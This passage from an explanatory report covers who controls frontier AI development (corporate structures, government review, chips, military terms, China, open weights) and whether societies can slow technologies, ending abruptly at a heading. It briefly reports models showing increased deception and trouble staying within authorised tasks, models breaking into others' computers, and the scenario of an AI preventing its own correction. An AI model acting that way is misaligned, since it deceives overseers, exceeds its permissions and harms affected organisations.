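| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | No other shareholder |

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. When this arrangement was completed in October 2025, the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in the company, worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

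The two attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, directors must consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block company actions on those matters. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to a summary of legal research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. The Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed what OpenAI should include in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general could judge whether it was keeping to its mission.

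OpenAI's history shows that legal power may give little actual control. Its nonprofit board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it could not keep the company together without him. Almost all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

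Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a more elaborate structure in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this financial independence is meant to let them balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

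Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. People who buy shares on the stock market split the remaining 49.9% and, according to the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the founders own only about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. They would lose the votes attached to those shares but keep their say over the special share. The special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

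The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors it had elected and three it had not. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, and the agreement governing the trust was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

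Legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians", because they can sacrifice investors' profits to a mission and nobody outside elects them. They found only one earlier case of this arrangement, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever, for years. They think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to suffer such a breakdown. Their concern is mainly for investors, but the public also has no way to vote the guardians out if they misjudge what benefits humanity.

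The other three developers have no such guardians. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. DeepMind's founders sought more legal independence for years, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. Meta's shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated the proposals.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). One class of SpaceX shares carries ten votes each and elects a majority of the board. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of all votes before the company's planned listing. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which investment officials objected that Musk would have this control with only 42% of the equity, and that nobody could remove him as chief executive or chairman without a vote by holders of the ten-vote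 shares.

Employees have some influence because AI companies cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated, a demand the board could meet quickly. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. No single employer could meet this request, which may be why they wrote to the government.

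Competition also limits the choices executives feel they have. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals otherwise. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of the pacing programme only if the whole industry does. Executives still have a choice, though, as Anthropic showed when it later delayed training its next model. Those who say that rivals leave them no alternative also have a commercial reason to believe it.

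### When to release a model

Developers normally test a model against their own safety standards and then decide whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

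OpenAI gave up sales to do this, so its internal standard evidently influences its decisions to some extent. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published at almost the same time, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started to break into other organisations' computers. An outsider could not have predicted from the company's published policies which warnings its executives would act on.

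The US government has gained a role in the release of AI models without passing a law. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The White House insisted that this was voluntary, writing "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

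Later that month, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic was selling Fable again by the autumn, but the withdrawal showed that the government could overrule a developer's decision to release a model even though its own review process was voluntary. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer for review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already warned that the order, which disclaims any licensing power, could become mandatory in practice.

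The public can see very little of this process. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was assigned to design the review framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the tests could help a developer prepare a model to pass them or help an attacker find weaknesses. It is harder to justify keeping secret which models the framework covers or what happens when a model fails.

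### Who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The choice was probably sensible, since a general release would have given the model to attackers and defenders at the same time. It also meant that a private company decided which organisations would get protection first, and those left out had no right of appeal.

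The advantage did not last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A developer can refuse to sell a dangerous ability, but it controls access only until a competitor catches up.

Early access to a model also gives its developer power, because the company can use it internally for months before customers or regulators see it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government's framework would limit this use during the 30-day review. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log every access, and even the developer's employees would have limited use of them. If the government enforces that rule, it will have more access to the most advanced models during the review than the people who built them.

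A dispute in December concerned access to discoveries made with AI. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to them and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

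The NSA's request was not an order, so the companies could decline it. The agency also has its own interests, since it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness could help it read them. Only the two companies and the government can judge whether the restrictions are too loose or too tight, so everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to rely on their judgement.

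### Who supplies the chips and the money

Frontier developers need more compute than almost any other organisation can afford. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined 500 large AI computing clusters and found that companies owned 80% of the computing power in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, when governments and universities owned much of it. About 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift towards private ownership is too large to be due to sampling error.

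Spending has since grown greatly. In early 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on its AI business in the first quarter, according to filings quoted in *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026). This was about three-quarters of its capital spending and several times what it spent on rockets.

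Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue at that rate. They make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast, and they limit its later decisions because a developer that slows down still has to pay for its data centres.

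Developers also rent compute from one another. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Musk, who has no vote at Anthropic, can therefore take away some of its compute within three months, though SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with compute, own part of the company, and sell AI that competes with Claude.

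Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies most of the world's AI chips. When chips are scarce, its decisions about who gets them first affect which developers can train the largest models. Google and Amazon have reduced their dependence by designing their own chips. But all three companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on a Dutch company, ASML, for machines that nobody else makes. Any of these companies could delay AI developers, though supplying chips or machines doesn't let them choose what AI learns to do. The American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments know this and decide where the chips and machines may be exported.

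Chip suppliers also invest in AI developers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Such deals help a developer grow, but they also give the supplier a reason to want more AI training.

Ordinary investors provide money but get little power in return. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). The listing did make the company more transparent, because its prospectus disclosed its finances and voting rules and included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI, which has postponed its own listing,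 publishes much less. Basu reports that in September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### What the military may use

Developers set terms for military customers, and a government that dislikes the terms can retaliate. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. It declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting the company. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department at about the same time.

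Axios reported that by May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation and adopt new Anthropic models. The change came after the government saw from Mythos what it might miss out on. The government could cut Anthropic off from contracts, but it also wanted a capability that few companies could supply, so each side had some leverage over the other. Anthropic kept its models out of certain uses but could not prevent those uses, because the military could buy from another company.

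A company can change its terms without asking anyone. After protests by its employees, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Congress can legislate on military AI and courts can review some procurement decisions, but contracts are often secret. The public learned about the conditions in Anthropic's contract because the two sides quarrelled openly.

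### Whose safety standard counts

American federal law sets no general safety standard for frontier models, though some states and the European Union have begun to regulate them. The main national agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now takes part in its place. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that surpass people. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the industry's compute, did not sign the accord.

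The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu and Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

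The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

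These arrangements resemble financial auditing, in which companies also choose and pay their auditors. But financial auditors check accounts against standards the company did not write, and they can lose their licence for a dishonest report. Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standard and has to hire the auditor a month before that standard is due. A review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in OpenAI's proposed federal rules, which listed severe-risk tests and third-party audits as obligations but did not mention the earlier steps they depended on.

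Board oversight will also vary by company. Musk can elect every director of SpaceX, and Zuckerberg every director of Meta, so an "independent" committee at either company would review decisions by the man who can replace its members. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a nonprofit or a trust chooses most directors, which gives a committee somewhat better protection. The accord may still be useful, because an auditor inside the company could notice problems that outsiders would miss, and a company that broke a public promise to the president would embarrass itself. But so far the government has mostly set a timetable and let the companies decide what counts as safe.

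### China's companies and government

Chinese companies make many of the same decisions as American ones, but their government has far more direct power over them. The main developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the younger companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, chose to pursue general AI without state funding.

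The state's clearest power is over the release of AI services. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The content must reflect "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list of registered services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. The assessments are not public, but Chinese citizens can look up which services the state has approved, while Americans have no such list for the models in Washington's confidential review.

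The measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Their main purpose is to control the content of chatbot responses, and they leave a company free to train a very capable model for internal use. Chinese and American developers have similar freedom to do this.

The Chinese state can also influence companies through ownership. Government bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and these "golden shares" can carry a board seat or special rights. Officials also have informal influence, because a company that needs permits, state customers and the goodwill of regulators will often do what they suggest. The government sets broad goals as well, such as the target in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% use by 2027. This target encourages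 companies to spread AI through the economy more than it directs what they invent.

The American and Chinese governments have the most control over Chinese developers through access to chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2024 Liang told the Chinese publication Waves that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In 2025 Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed its sale in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying it, partly to build up domestic suppliers. Chinese developers might well have bought the chips if neither government had interfered.

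China's AI companies compete with one another for users, staff and compute, and the state has shown at least as much interest in political control and industrial use as in superintelligence. The country is therefore not a single decision-maker racing to build it. But if the leadership decided to stop a project, no Chinese company could refuse the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

### How open-weight models spread the decisions

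A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most control over who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that let anyone copy, modify and sell it. Companies around the world soon offered their own versions, some without the original political censorship, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could recall them.

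By late 2026, the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the strongest closed ones. If a developer withholds an ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos, anyone may therefore be able to download something similar only a few months later. Governments also find it harder to regulate thousands of users than six companies. Fortune found that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models under the secret American framework, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

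Publishing a model's weights gives other people some power over that model, but whoever can pay for the next frontier model still controls its development. A hospital that adapts an open model has real control over how it uses AI, but it had no part in choosing what the model learned and can't compel the developer to publish the next version. After Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for years, Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Running the largest open models also takes expensive chips, so many people use them through a cloud company.

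### Do a handful of companies decide?

A handful of companies decide what AI to train, and control is, if anything, even more concentrated than that suggests. At Meta and SpaceX, one man at each company has enough votes to decide. At Alphabet two people do, and at Anthropic seven founders share the largest block of votes. Billions of people will live with the results, and nearly all of them can influence these choices only as customers.

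The phrase is less accurate about what happens after training. The US government has withdrawn a model from the public, blacklisted a supplier, and reviews unreleased models under secret rules. China's government decides which services its citizens may use. Yet neither government has tried to take over deciding what to build, and the US has mostly intervened after a company discovered something alarming. Governments have shown that they can overrule developers, but so far they have done so case by case, without telling the public what would make them act again.

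"Decide" is also too strong a word if it suggests that these companies could collectively choose a different future whenever they liked. Any one of them can speed up AI development by going ahead, because its rivals will then try to match it. But OpenAI could shelve its own model, or Anthropic could withhold Mythos, and the others would still continue. The power to speed up AI is therefore highly concentrated, while slowing it down would take an agreement among the companies or a government willing to impose one.

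## Can a society slow or redirect a technology like this?

Societies have slowed or stopped several technologies, but mostly ones that had affordable substitutes or offered little to anyone who defied the restrictions. Frontier AI comes from about ten developers and needs conspicuous data centres, which should make it easier to restrain than many technologies. But a company or country that kept going while others stopped could gain a great deal. Some writers think incentives like this have already determined AI's future.

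### Does technology follow its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul defended a sweeping version in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from assembly lines to advertising. Once people accept efficiency as the standard, he argued, they no longer really choose between methods, because measurement determines which one they use. New techniques also cause problems that people solve with still more techniques, so the system grows without anyone directing it.

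In his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that inventions come in a certain order because each needs knowledge and tools from earlier ones, which is why several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. But he thought technology dominated society mainly in a particular period, when markets had set technical change free and institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, people could gain more control over technology by building better institutions.

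Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, applied determinism to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The essay claims that civilisation's course "has already been fixed, predetermined by hard physical constraints" and by economic incentives. Its evidence includes simultaneous inventions and isolated societies that developed similar technologies. Mechanize concludes that AI will automate all work whatever anyone prefers, so a country can only choose whether to lead or follow. The company hopes to profit from automation, but critics still need to address its evidence.

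Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so the world would still have had telephones if either man had given up. This shows that one inventor's refusal rarely prevents an invention, but not that a joint refusal would fail, because nobody was trying to prevent telephones. Isolated societies adopted similar inventions thousands of years apart, a much longer delay than people who want to slow AI are asking for.

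The political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul seriously but thought people were sleepwalking rather than powerless. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he described a Chicago factory whose owner installed new moulding machines in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and the owner dropped them after three years, once they had served his purpose of getting rid of the skilled workers who ran the union. Ellul's theory would instead predict that machines are chosen for their efficiency. Winner also thought some technologies leave less room for choice once they exist. Any government that owns nuclear weapons, for example, needs a strict chain of command, whatever its politics.

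AI might become a technology of this kind. A short Hoover Institution commentary says that AI's fate will depend on the uses people design, and that "We are still driving the story." That may be true of today's AI, but people who fear superintelligence doubt it would remain true of a much more capable system.

Katja Grace, who helped found AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more common than technologists assume. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and new recreational drugs, which people have slowed or largely left alone despite their value to someone. Restraint can evidently also be unwise. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year.

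Grace also disputed the idea that AI developers are in an arms race they cannot safely leave. In a typical arms race, each side is better off armed whatever the other side does. But developers gain nothing by being first to build an AI system that would probably kill them. This argument persuades only people who believe the danger is large, and a developer who puts the risk at 1% may still think winning is worth it.

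### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a society that is free to redirect a technology may not learn in time how it should. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city in 1900 could have planned its streets so that people needed few cars, but it had little reason to. By the time it had many reasons, a century later, its suburbs depended on cars.

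Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could correct later, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. They could do this by keeping alternatives available, watching for errors, and preferring technologies that are easy to change. Developers can partly follow this advice with AI because they release it in versions. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face revealed a fault in OpenAI's agents while the company could still retrain them.

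Losing control of AI would be a more serious problem than Collingridge had in mind. A city can remove unwanted motorways at great expense, but a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals might prevent anyone from correcting it. A society that waits for clear evidence could therefore act too late, but acting early may mean giving up great benefits because of a danger that was never real.

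### When restraint has worked

Molecular biologists have come closest to solving the dilemma. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They let most of the work resume with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

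Asilomar shows that researchers can act before harm occurs. But they paused for only about seven months, and nobody stood to make a fortune by going first. Most of them also depended on public agencies that could withdraw their grants.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, and nobody has since shown that a cloned human baby exists. Bans in many countries are part of the reason. Cloning is also difficult and likely to produce sick children, and people who want a baby have other ways to have one.

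Researchers had also widely agreed not to make heritable changes to human embryos, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so. Twin girls had already been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, although doctors had safer ways to protect them from their father's infection. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. His case shows that one person can break a worldwide norm without ending it, since other scientists condemned him and did not rush to catch up.

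The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the best example of countries restraining a technology that was already entrenched. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments later added a fund to help poorer members comply. DuPont, the largest producer, supported limits once it expected to sell replacements. Countries have now ended nearly all production of the chemicals.

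Someone broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could trace it because anyone can measure the gas in the air. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme had the opposite outcome. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government helped draft the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian laboratories. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior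 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

These outcomes roughly follow four features of each case.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Visibility of a breach | Gain from a breach | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Specialist laboratories | Fairly high, because researchers publish | A few months' lead | Safer versions of the same experiments |
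| Human cloning and embryo editing | Any skilled fertility laboratory | Low at first, higher after a birth | Small for most people | Other fertility treatment, embryo screening |
| CFCs | A limited number of producers | High, through air samples | Modest profit | Affordable replacements |
| Biological weapons | Governments | Very low | A possible military advantage | Other weapons |
| Frontier AI | About ten developers, mostly American or Chinese | High for large data centres, low for their use | Potentially enormous | Existing or specialised AI, for some purposes |

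The small number of actors seems to make AI easier to restrain, but the gain from cheating makes it harder. A company that went ahead alone could take its rivals' customers, and a government might gain a lasting military advantage. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it looks the same whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. Specialised AI is enough for some purposes, such as a drug company's work on proteins, but it can't substitute for a system that does every job.

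The comparison is therefore evidence that societies can sometimes restrain a useful technology, but it does not show that restraining AI would be easy. None of the successful cases required powerful actors to give up, for years, something they believed could decide who dominates the world.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Taking precautions slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

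A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d, so overtaking is worth at most about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, so the follower prefers that as long as s is no more than d ÷ e. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader therefore sets its safety at d ÷ e, or at 1 if d ÷ e is larger.

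If the teams' capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the lead is 0.2. With total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose two teams are total enemies and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages about 67%. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance is 50%. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, while an uninformed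 team might give up safety for nothing.

Several of these assumptions are unrealistic. The teams in the model can only choose their own level of safety, but real developers can also sign agreements, and governments can regulate them. The model also has a single winner, but AI companies have sold competing products for years and regularly overtake one another. Some work on safety makes a product better, because customers want AI that follows instructions. These differences make the real situation less bleak than the example.

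Other differences make the real race more dangerous than the model. The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, while real developers disagree about the risk and may underestimate it. A leader that sees little danger will neglect safety even when no competitor is close. The model is therefore unreliable for estimating probabilities, but it gives a good reason to examine two things that policy can change: how far ahead the leader is and how much the competitors fear one another's success.

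### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can also cause trouble without racing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. If several laboratories could each release a risky technology, and each honestly estimates whether the release would do more good than harm, some will overestimate the benefit. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everybody, and it is also the most likely to have made a mistake.

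If each of N independent actors goes ahead with probability p, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 10% each, the chance that someone goes ahead is 41% with five actors and 65% with ten. To keep the overall risk at 10% with five actors, each actor's probability would have to be only about 2%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that such actors give weight to one another's judgement, for instance by going ahead only if most of the others would. He Jiankui's experiment fits their description well, because thousands of scientists could have edited an embryo and the norm depended on every one of them following it.

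AI developers do not make independent decisions, however. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and watch one another's releases. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance that someone went ahead would be 10%, not 41%. The formula also leaves out competition, which gives the other companies a reason to follow once one goes ahead. Actors also face the choice repeatedly. If five independent actors each had a 10% chance of going ahead every year, the chance that at least one had done so by the end of the third year would be 79%.

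The formula also treats the decision as final, although others can often intervene. A biologist can edit an embryo with equipment found in many laboratories, but a frontier AI developer needs a steady supply of chips and electricity. A supplier or government can cut these off, as American export controls have partly done with chips for Chinese developers.

### How fast AI research was moving in 2026

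The faster a technology advances, the less time a society has to decide what to do about it. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

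METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, an index that combines scores on many tests, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

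The result depends partly on how one analyses the tests. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests also have clear answers, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible and fits the warning about information in the racing model, but the public cannot check the finding that matters most.

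A doubling in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speed-up at roughly ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unpublished evidence. Progress comes from both bigger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The estimate also allows for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

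Cotra calculates that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI without human involvement, as Good imagined. Extrapolation is weak evidence for something so large, especially when it rests on about one year of data from one company. Even Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

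Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic found it hard to say when its rule applied, even though it had written the rule in advance and had all the data.

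Faster progress makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. If AI improves at twice the old rate, a law that takes two years to pass has to deal with what would once have been four years of change.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

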